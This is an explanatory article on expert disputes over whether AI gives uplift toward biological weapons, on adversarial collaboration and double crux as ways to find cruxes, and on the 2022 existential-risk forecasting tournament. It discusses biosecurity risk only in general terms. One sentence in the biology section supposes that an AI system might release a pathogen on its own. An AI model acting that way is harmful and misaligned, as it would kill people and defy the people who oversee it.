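# Adversarial collaboration and the search for cruxes in expert disputes over AI uplift

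## What experts dispute about AI uplift, and what a crux is

AI uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet. The term comes up mostly in arguments about misuse, especially about biological weapons. Chatbots can explain laboratory methods to anyone who asks, and experts disagree about how much this raises the chance of a deliberate epidemic. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, trace the question to a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within an hour, chatbots had named pathogens that might cause a pandemic and suggested ways to get them. Researchers have run many tests since then, but experts still disagree.

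In several projects since 2022, researchers have asked the opposing experts the narrower question of what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict uncertain events, ran most of these projects. Some were adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree decide in advance what evidence would count and then gather or judge it together.

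### Measuring uplift

An uplift study compares how many people succeed in a group that works with an AI model and in a group that works without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses the baseline, which is usually internet access. Against that baseline, a chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

Studies differ considerably in what they count as uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), uplift means that a person needs less expertise, time or money to do something. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, where AI helps someone write a better plan, from "real uplift", where AI helps someone do the work at the bench. Much of the dispute over biology depends on whether knowledge-based uplift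 predicts real uplift.

Even when experts agree on the counts, they can report uplift as a ratio or as a difference. Suppose that one of 1,000 untrained people succeeds at a task without AI (0.1%), and five succeed with it (0.5%). Suppose also that 200 of 1,000 trained biologists succeed without AI (20%), and all 1,000 succeed with it (100%). Both groups show a fivefold uplift, but AI enables four more people to succeed in the first group (0.4 percentage points) and 800 more in the second (80 percentage points).

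Measuring uplift as a ratio and as a difference can also rank groups in opposite orders. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, imagines an AI system that raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%, and the share of biologists with a laboratory doctorate from 20% to 40%. The graduates gain more by ratio (elevenfold against twofold), but the biologists gain more by difference (20 points against 10). Righetti counts about 20 million such graduates and only 150,000 such biologists, so the system would enable two million more graduates but only 30,000 more biologists. Righetti estimates that well under one in a million people in any of the groups would try to make a virus in a given year.

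A test's maximum score also limits how large a ratio can be. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at a test in which the AI company Anthropic set fivefold uplift as its threshold for significant additional risk. The group with only the internet had scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, so either the scoring allowed more than 100% or no model could reach the threshold, and Anthropic had not published enough for them to tell which.

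High baselines also matter in practice. Chan and colleagues note that states and other well-funded groups may get little relative uplift because they are already capable, but a modest improvement in their capabilities could matter more in absolute terms. At the extreme, both the AI group and the control group succeed nearly every time. The danger is then already high, but *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* points out that safeguards on AI models would do little to reduce it.

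### The two positions on biology

On one view, the world has been protected so far mainly because few people know how to make a biological weapon, and AI is weakening that protection. Much of the relevant science is public, but it is scattered and written for specialists. A beginner doesn't know which paper to trust or what to do when an experiment fails. A chatbot gathers the material, explains it at the user's level, and can troubleshoot over video. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, the best model of mid-2025 scored 43.8%, while virologists answering in their own specialities averaged 22.1%. Sceptics usually reply that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and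 McKelvey (2025) reject that premise, citing cases of people without formal expertise, including a Norwegian ultranationalist in 2011. They also argue that existing tests miss the help AI gives to people who are already skilled. In 2025, several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

On the other view, information was never the main obstacle. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, bases this case on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. Biological weapons are hard to make and work poorly as weapons, because an attacker can't aim or time a virus and can't vaccinate his own side without giving the plan away. A bomb or a gun is nearly always a better way to kill people, and AI makes those attacks easier too, so it does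 little to make biology more attractive by comparison. An attacker who chooses biology anyway still needs equipment and materials that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that a weapons programme has to make many stages of work function together, which takes more than a good answer to each separate question. The early controlled studies fit this view. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, statistically non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and a study by the research institute RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without AI.

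Those studies used models that are now old. The newer evidence differs by type of task, and Chan and colleagues conclude, as of September 2026, that uplift exists but mainly affects digital rather than physical work. People in either camp could accept this conclusion. They still disagree about the danger partly because, as Olvera observes, AI researchers start by looking for steps that AI could make easier, while biosecurity practitioners start by looking for the steps that stop people.

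### Three kinds of disagreement

Some of the dispute is about facts that somebody could test fairly soon, such as how often novices with a chatbot complete a given laboratory task and how many people could do it already. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, with more in industry. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started from a larger population and ended with 40 to 70. The estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred because the two experts disagreed on two empirical, if delicate, questions: how difficult one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice unauthorised work.

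People who accept the same test result may still disagree about what it implies outside the test. Righetti tried to make that inference explicit with a model that multiplies estimates of how many people could carry out an attack, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would cause an epidemic. He supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers to plan. In his model, this raises the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The median estimate among the reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters, rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Anyone who disputes the conclusion can at least identify which of the model's estimates they would change.

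The size of an effect in a test may differ from its size in the real world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would be associated with only a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is roughly what we would expect if laboratory skill is one of several barriers.

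Written tests are harder still to interpret. Ho and Berg argue that a poor score is reassuring but a good one is ambiguous, because the test leaves out so much of the real work. Specialists also write the questions in technical language, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) raises the possibility that novices don't know how to ask for the same help. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical paper, calls for more precise threat models (accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm) and for tests with clear controls and realistic conditions.

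Experts also disagree about how much weight a theoretical argument deserves against the historical record, a dispute that has little to do with biology. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The theoretical argument is that attacks have been rare because few people are capable of them, that AI will end this shortage, and that some of the newly capable people will be malicious. Each step is plausible, but it remains in question whether a chain of plausible steps justifies an estimate of the risk far above one based on the record alone.

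*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the same division in a 2023 project on whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The worried participants were more willing to rely on arguments with several logical steps. The sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help in forecasting, and relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. A laboratory trial can provide evidence for one step in such an argument, but it can't show how far to trust multi-step arguments in general.

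### Forecasts, updates and cruxes

The projects ask people for numbers to find out which of these disagreements matters most. A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that a stated event has happened. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 FRI study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. Assuming that AI models had gained several hypothetical abilities, the median rose to 1.5%, another fivefold rise, of 1.2 percentage points. The 1.5% is not a prediction that the abilities will arrive. An update is a change in a person's stated probability after new evidence or argument. An expert who sees the abilities arrive and moves from 0.3% to 1.5% has updated by exactly as much as the conditional forecast implied.

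Many of the people who give such numbers are superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. They usually know less virology than the experts, but they have shown skill at estimating probabilities, which a career in virology doesn't necessarily teach.

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger disputed question. Conditional forecasts reveal cruxes by asking for the person's probability on the larger question if the answer is yes, then if it is no, and checking whether the two differ. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by the chances of a yes and a no, the two estimates must average 25%, because if she expected the answer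 to raise her estimate on balance, she should have raised it already.

An important fact is easy to mistake for a crux, but it isn't one if both sides already accept it. Suppose Ada puts the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic at 1% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. A trial reports that AI doubled novices' success in the laboratory, and both believe it. Ada thinks attacks have been rare because few people had the skill. Ben thinks hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack, so doubling the number of people who could would change the risk very little. If the researchers withdrew the trial, Ben would keep his estimate. Ada would lower hers, so the finding matters to her, but it isn't a crux because she and Ben agree on it.

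A better question for the pair would be why people who set out to make biological weapons in the past gave up. Suppose historians are about to open a set of case files. Ada thinks it 75% likely that the files will show a lack of skill, and Ben thinks it 10% likely. Their conditional forecasts might be these:

| | Ada | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the files open | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
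| Files show a lack of skill | 1.2% | 0.55% | 0.65 |
| Files show other reasons | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.35 |

Either answer brings them closer, measured in points. (By ratio, the second answer barely helps: Ada is at ten times Ben's figure before the files open and still at eight times afterwards.)

Real forecasters have had something like Ada and Ben's first conversation, again about AI and extinction rather than biology. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at around 90%. But the experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by then at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

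### Why direct evidence is scarce

In most fields, people with such different estimates could wait and count, but here that would take far too long. Righetti, for example, gives the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker as 0.15% without the AI help he imagines and 1.0% with it. A decade with no such epidemic is about 98.5% likely at the lower rate and still about 90% likely at the higher one. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence about which rate was right, even though one is nearly seven times the other.

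Researchers also cannot directly test whether AI helps people make biological weapons. Asking volunteers to make one would be dangerous, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even studying AI assistance in weapons development, or publishing such a study, could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments classify much of what they know, especially about state programmes, and some developers withhold their results for fear of helping an attacker.

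Ho and Berg note that a stand-in will overstate uplift if the task is too simple, or if the researchers provide a working laboratory that a real attacker would have had to build. It will understate uplift if the trial lasts weeks and a real attempt would last much longer, or if paid volunteers give up where a determined person would carry on. Nobody knows how large either error is. Righetti drew on case studies, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other kinds of rare event, but his 90% range for his AI scenario still ran from 0.15% to about 13% a year.

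## How adversarial collaboration works and how often it changes minds

Psychologists developed adversarial collaboration for disputes in which each side kept running experiments that supported its own view. Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke published an early example in 1988. Latham and Erez disagreed about whether helping to set a goal makes people more committed to it and improves their performance. Erez's experiments suggested that it does, while Latham's suggested that it makes little difference. Locke acted as mediator.

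*It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how Latham and Erez investigated why their goal-setting studies had produced conflicting results. They reviewed each other's studies and then, with Locke present, listed differences that might explain the conflict, such as the importance of the task and the country where the experiment took place. Some of these differences were missing from the published papers. They designed four experiments together and found that the main cause was the instructions. When assigning a goal, Erez had only told people what score to reach, while Latham had thanked them, explained the task and assured them that the goal was difficult but attainable. With that encouragement, assigned goals worked as well as goals that people had helped to set.

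The name "adversarial collaboration" came later, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who disliked the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he complains that critics often refute the weakest argument in a caricature of their opponent's position and then claim to have destroyed the whole position. The psychologist Lee Jussim does not share his distaste. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, an exchange with Clark and Ferguson, Jussim objects that the best way to correct the record is to attempt to correct it.

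Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock now run the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, which helps scientists set up such studies. According to *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (2022), it had 10 projects under way by July 2022, with several dozen researchers from about 30 institutions. Tetlock also co-authored the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI risk with Rosenberg and colleagues.

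### The Linda experiments

Kahneman's dispute with Ralph Hertwig concerned a well-known puzzle about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call the error a conjunction effect. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had explained it by saying that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller.

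Hertwig thought the wording caused these answers, at least when the question asks for numbers of people. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests don't all have to be both. A person who estimates how many women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists" may therefore be counting everyone in either group, in which case a high number would not be a mistake.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested this in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig proposed a less ambiguous phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He predicted that the effect would vanish with this wording, while Kahneman predicted that it would persist. Different groups of students then estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. In the first experiment, each student also estimated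 the number of high school teachers, as a filler question.

| Average estimate out of 100 | "Bank tellers" | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One filler question | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| No filler question | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five filler questions, with ranking | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman, though both men had wrongly predicted that a third wording, "who are", would remove the effect. Each side could then propose one more study. Hertwig removed the filler question, and the effect disappeared with "and are" but not with "and", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman added five filler questions and asked the students to rank the groups before estimating their size, and the effect returned with both wordings.

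Afterwards each man wrote his own discussion. Kahneman thought the two experiments with filler questions had conclusively refuted Hertwig's explanation, but called the result without fillers a complete surprise. He suggested that people who see only one description read it more carefully. He admitted that he had thought of this after seeing the data, and proposed testing it by mildly distracting the students, which should bring the error back if he was right. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity had mattered less in the experiments with fillers, but thought it explained the experiment without them well. He also noticed that between the second and third experiments the estimate for bank tellers had fallen from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimate for "and are" had hardly moved. A researcher might therefore create or remove the effect by choosing different fillers.

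They agreed that filler questions encourage people to compare, which makes the effect more likely, but they still disagreed about why. Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 1,032 participants. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect appeared for Linda but not for a second fictional character, James. The Linda result gave no support for Hertwig's explanation.

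The 2001 paper presented the method as new. After Locke told Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman about the 1988 study, they published an *Erratum* (2001) with an apology.

### The procedure

Kahneman recalls that working with Hertwig was sometimes quite unpleasant, because both wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other. Their paper ends with a protocol that reflects this. Most of the steps below come from that protocol, but the first was added later.

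1. Each side restates the other's view until the other side accepts the wording. This guards against the caricatures that Kahneman complained about.
2. The two sides design a study together. Before they run it, they say which results would change their minds, at least to some extent, and how they would interpret results that went against them. A neutral arbiter writes this down.
3. The arbiter referees disagreements and controls the data. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other side alone, and the article has to explain what happened.
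4. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may propose one more after seeing the results.
5. Both sides sign a single article. The arbiter can write up the results and the conclusions they share, and each side adds its own discussion if they still disagree. They agree on the length of these discussions beforehand.

Agreeing on a fair test can take a lot of work. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) examined whether conservatives, or people at both political extremes, hold their beliefs more rigidly than others. The opponents listed 44 measures of rigidity that researchers had used, and threw out every one that any of them thought flawed. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. A moderator who had taken no part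 in the design analysed the data. Everyone accepted the test, but its results apply only to that measure.

### Double crux

Double crux is a conversational technique in which two people who disagree each look for their own cruxes and hope to find one they share. It comes from the rationalist community, a loose network of people who want to improve their own reasoning. Many of them write on the website LessWrong, where *Adversarial Collaboration (Dispute Protocol)* summarises Kahneman's method.

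Suppose one person thinks a company should stop its chatbot from answering advanced virology questions, and another disagrees. The first believes that novices do much better in the laboratory with the chatbot than with the internet, the second believes that they don't, and each would change their mind about the restriction if they were wrong about this. They can then discuss how much the chatbot helps novices in the laboratory instead of arguing about the restriction.

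Two people can do a double crux in an afternoon, whereas the adversarial collaboration between Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein took six or seven years to produce a joint paper on when to trust expert intuition. But a double crux doesn't include an agreed experiment, and no referee records what each person said would change their mind. If the two people already know of good evidence about novices, the conversation may settle the matter. Otherwise, they have identified a good question that someone still has to answer.

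### How often participants change their minds

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) searched for published adversarial collaborations in psychology and neighbouring fields, added a few unpublished ones, and wrote to all 87 participants in the 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied. Most completed a 10-question survey, and the rest gave interviews. The researchers then sorted the answers into categories.

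About 34% of the small sample (roughly ten people) reported that beliefs had changed, 24% (roughly seven) reported no change, and 41% (roughly twelve) gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. A typical complicated answer was that the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side, and five people complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

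Even the 34% is hard to interpret. The survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so a yes could refer to the opponent. Nobody had measured the participants' beliefs before and after, so the figures don't measure the size of any change and depend on memory, and people may forget how sure they once were. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the sample leaves out the people most likely to have had a bad experience.

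The survey is better evidence about what the work is like. Most participants found it harder than their other projects, but conflict was usually minor or absent, and 27 of the 29 would do it again (nine of them with reservations). Most also rated the research as better than their other work, and nobody rated it as worse. Those ratings are self-assessments too, but they have a plausible explanation. Kahneman argues that researchers unknowingly choose experiments that are likely to support their views, and an opponent will push for ones that might not. An arbiter similarly told Isch and colleagues that the two teams, working separately, would have made different choices and reached confident, contradictory results.

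### A collaboration with AI assistance

One recent project did ask about beliefs when the results came in, and used large language models to help set up the experiments. The dispute began with *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues, 2022), which reported that people overestimate how many members of a minority they have seen. In one experiment, White Americans who looked at displays of Black and White faces overestimated whichever group was rarer, but by more when the rarer faces were Black. Kardosh and colleagues concluded that knowing who is a minority in society adds to the effect.

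Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*. The faces had appeared on a white background, where darker faces stand out more. When they repeated the experiment on both white and black backgrounds, the pattern depended on the background. They got the same pattern with light and dark grey circles, which have no social meaning.

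The two camps then worked together with Mellers, Yuan and colleagues on *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026. The language models extracted each side's claims, organised them to show the central disagreements, and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two studies that varied both which group was rare in the display and which group was a minority where the participants lived. This helps to separate the two explanations, because if only brightness mattered, the same faces should produce the same error in people from any community. People overestimated rare faces more when those faces also belonged to a local minority, as Kardosh and colleagues had claimed. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

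Mellers and her co-authors acknowledge that there was no comparison group working without the AI, so we can't tell whether the AI caused this. A well-designed experiment might have had the same effect on its own. They suggest that an AI tool may make a collaboration easier to start and may seem more impartial, which is plausible but untested.

### Explaining the results away

Kahneman raised the main objection to the method. About 40 years before his lecture, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would explain why it fitted her theory after all. When she finally designed a test of his theory and the result contradicted it, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit",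 because people seem to become cleverer when they have a bad result to explain.

He thought they do it in good faith. Before an experiment, it's hard to see how your theory could survive a result it doesn't predict, so you agree that the test is fair. Once you know the result, it's much easier to work backwards to an extra assumption that rescues the theory. If this is right, people are poor judges of what would change their minds, which is also a problem for double crux.

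The usual reply is that a written prediction at least makes the reinterpretation visible. The Linda experiments support this. Readers of the paper can see that Hertwig's prediction failed with filler questions and that Kahneman's failed without them. Kahneman labelled his new explanation as an afterthought and said how to test it. But neither man gave up his theory, and there was no clear winner. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) criticizes adversarial collaborations for typically ending this way, often with the opponents agreeing only that they need more research.

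The reply also depends on how precise the prediction was. Bowes and colleagues deliberately didn't fix in advance how large an effect would have to be to count. They found that conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Without a threshold, either side can call that a small victory or a defeat for the people who predicted a difference, without contradicting anything it wrote earlier.

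Conditional forecasts make it easier to see when someone hasn't updated. If she writes down that a certain trial result would lower her estimate from 1.0% to 0.4%, but stays at 1.0% after getting that result, everybody can see that she didn't update as she predicted. She can still say that the trial was too short or used the wrong task. This is a serious problem for research on biological weapons, where every test uses a harmless substitute, so the forecast has to specify the trial as well as the result.

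Kahneman came to think that the opponents' own opinions matter less than they seem to. His example is behavioural priming research, which largely failed when other scientists tried to repeat it. The researchers never conceded, but everyone else learned that a graduate student shouldn't stake a career on it. Those failures came from replications, not adversarial collaborations, so the example shows only that a field can change its view without a concession. Still, it suggests that an adversarial collaboration may be worthwhile even if neither side changes its mind, provided that outsiders can tell whose predictions failed.

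### A checklist for later projects

These questions can help in judging a project that claims to bring opponents together:

- Do the participants really disagree, and do they include people with a strong commitment to each view?
- Has each side accepted the other's description of its position?
- Did both sides write down, before seeing the evidence, which results would move them and by how much?
- Is the evidence that they agreed on specific enough that they can't easily dispute later whether it has arrived?
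- Did a neutral person keep the record and control the data?
- Did the project produce new evidence, or did the participants only exchange arguments?
- Did the organisers measure everyone's beliefs before and after, and report who dropped out?
- Is there a comparison group, so that readers can tell whether the collaboration itself changed anyone's mind?
- Did both sides sign the final report, with room for each to say where it still disagrees?

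## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its missing debate on biology

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022, relied on open argument rather than a jointly designed test. FRI recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, biology and nuclear weapons. It asked them how likely various threats were to kill a tenth of humanity or cause human extinction by 2100, and offered cash prizes for good forecasts and useful arguments. Few people changed their minds. FRI did not let participants debate the worst biological risks.

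### Stages and incentives

Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with FRI's research director, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters and experts in teams with other experts, and let them revise their forecasts. Next it merged the two kinds of team. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words.

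To encourage persuasion, FRI had teammates vote on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners. It also promised prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due in 2024 and 2030.

The questions about 2100 won't resolve in time to score the forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which accurate forecasters predict the median answer of another group of accurate forecasters. The organisers can score that prediction within days. If the other group is trying to get the right answer and the two groups can't collude, forecasters' best guess about that group's median should be close to their best guess about the truth. But they might also score well just by knowing the conventional opinion, and Karger and his colleagues recommend treating such scores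 with caution.

In the tournament, FRI asked participants to predict some of the other participants' views. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. By the designers' standard, this is weak evidence that the risks are low.

### The result for AI

Measured in percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. (A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die within it.)

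Forecasts of extinction from AI moved a little. Before any discussion, the AI experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, they were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on even this convergence. The usual significance test assumes the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful after months of discussion, and news about AI safety may have reassured the experts meanwhile. The peer-reviewed account, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), concludes that "neither side materially moved the other's views" in four months of discussion.

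Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't gloomier about everything. Karger thinks the groups agree when they have a historical record to work from.

### What the groups thought about biology

FRI asked 14 main questions related to biology. None was about help from AI, and the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The answers therefore show how far apart people were on biological risk before the argument about chatbots began. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports these medians for 2100, the first four of which come from separate surveys:

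| Event by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters | Could participants discuss it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of people | 3% | 0.8% | No |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of people | 0.85% | 1% | No |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 1% | 0.01% | No |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% | No |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people | 10.25% | 4% | Yes |
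| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of people | 8.14% | 3.63% | Yes |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the probability that a natural pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity, but their estimates of the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed a hundredfold. Much of the gap on extinction comes from what they expected to happen after a catastrophe had begun. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a crude estimate that about one engineered catastrophe in three would end in extinction using the experts' figures, and about one in 80 using the superforecasters'.

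The near-agreement on natural pathogens is fragile. At the lower threshold of 1% of the population, the experts' figure was more than twice the superforecasters'. The first four rows come from the later survey, which only seven biorisk experts answered, so one or two different answers could have changed the expert median considerably.

The forecasts for earlier dates show when the groups expected the danger to come. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives the medians for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of people:

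| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biorisk experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |

Between 2030 and 2050, the experts' figure rises by nearly seven percentage points and the superforecasters' by just over one. From 2050 to 2100, both rise by only two or three points, so most of this disagreement is about the next few decades.

A policy decision can depend on which group is right. Clancy asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that it might also help people engineer viruses. He estimated that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, if the experts are right, anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should oppose faster science. If the superforecasters are right, that threshold is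 vastly higher.

### The arguments about pathogens

On the questions they could discuss, participants usually started from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past. For a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, most teams settled on a base rate of about 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Some teams noted that this implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Both groups' final forecasts were far lower, mainly because they thought vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance had reduced the risk below its historical level.

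Engineered pathogens have no such record, and teams couldn't agree on what to count. Some wanted only confirmed attacks, while others wanted to include failed attempts, or cases where someone would have used a biological weapon but couldn't get one. Most teams expected technology to put dangerous pathogens within reach of more people. They disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus that is lethal and contagious enough, and whether anyone who had one would manage to use it. Many also doubted that anyone would want a weapon that can't be aimed. Others replied that an attacker who wants to kill everyone doesn't need to aim, and that future weapons might be easier to target.

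The experts' answers about specific causes are hard to reconcile with their overall pessimism. They expected 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, compared with the superforecasters' two. But for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, their median was zero, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by others. The experts also expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than the superforecasters (0.5 against 0.68). Yet they gave an 8% chance that by 2050 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people.

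Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular causes. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a cause the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. An accident with an engineered pathogen could also account for some of the 8%, since the experts expected laboratory escapes. A debate in which the superforecasters pressed the experts on this might have been very informative.

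### The ban on discussion

FRI ruled out debate on the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens. It feared that written reasons and discussion would create information hazards, or information that could help someone do harm. A persuasive argument that a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity might have to explain how it would do so. Participants instead gave only numerical forecasts, in surveys before and after the tournament.

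This was a reasonable precaution, but it means that on these questions FRI measured a disagreement without testing whether argument could reduce it. The before-and-after surveys can't show how well debate works either, because nobody debated these questions between them. The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly, so the groups moved further apart. People may have reconsidered on their own or drawn on the discussion of other topics. The number of biorisk experts who answered also fell from 14 to seven.

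Participants did argue about pathogens that kill more than 1% of people. But Williams and Clancy give only the medians from the end of the tournament, which don't show whether the groups had started out further apart.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled waiting more than a week for most replies and forgetting the details by then. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and a single forecast about pandemics had taken 90 minutes. Another participant wanted calls to dig into the disagreements and doubted that a comment thread could ever serve that purpose.

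Karger concedes some of this. FRI didn't put people in a room, require a minimum number of hours together, or guide them towards the source of a disagreement. He remembers experts citing the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates and superforecasters replying that these were one man's opinion, after which the discussion made no progress. Morris, in a retrospective for FRI, reports that the organisers had expected argument to bring the groups closer to agreement. The organisers planned more structured adversarial collaborations, and the 2023 one on AI risk tested whether the disagreement had persisted because the groups engaged too little with each other.

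A second complaint, strongest in biology, is that the experts weren't the right ones. Of the 14 biorisk experts, eight were graduate students and one was a professor. Six worked on health security, but only one on synthetic biology. FRI had recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative. Worry about existential risk is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of all the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

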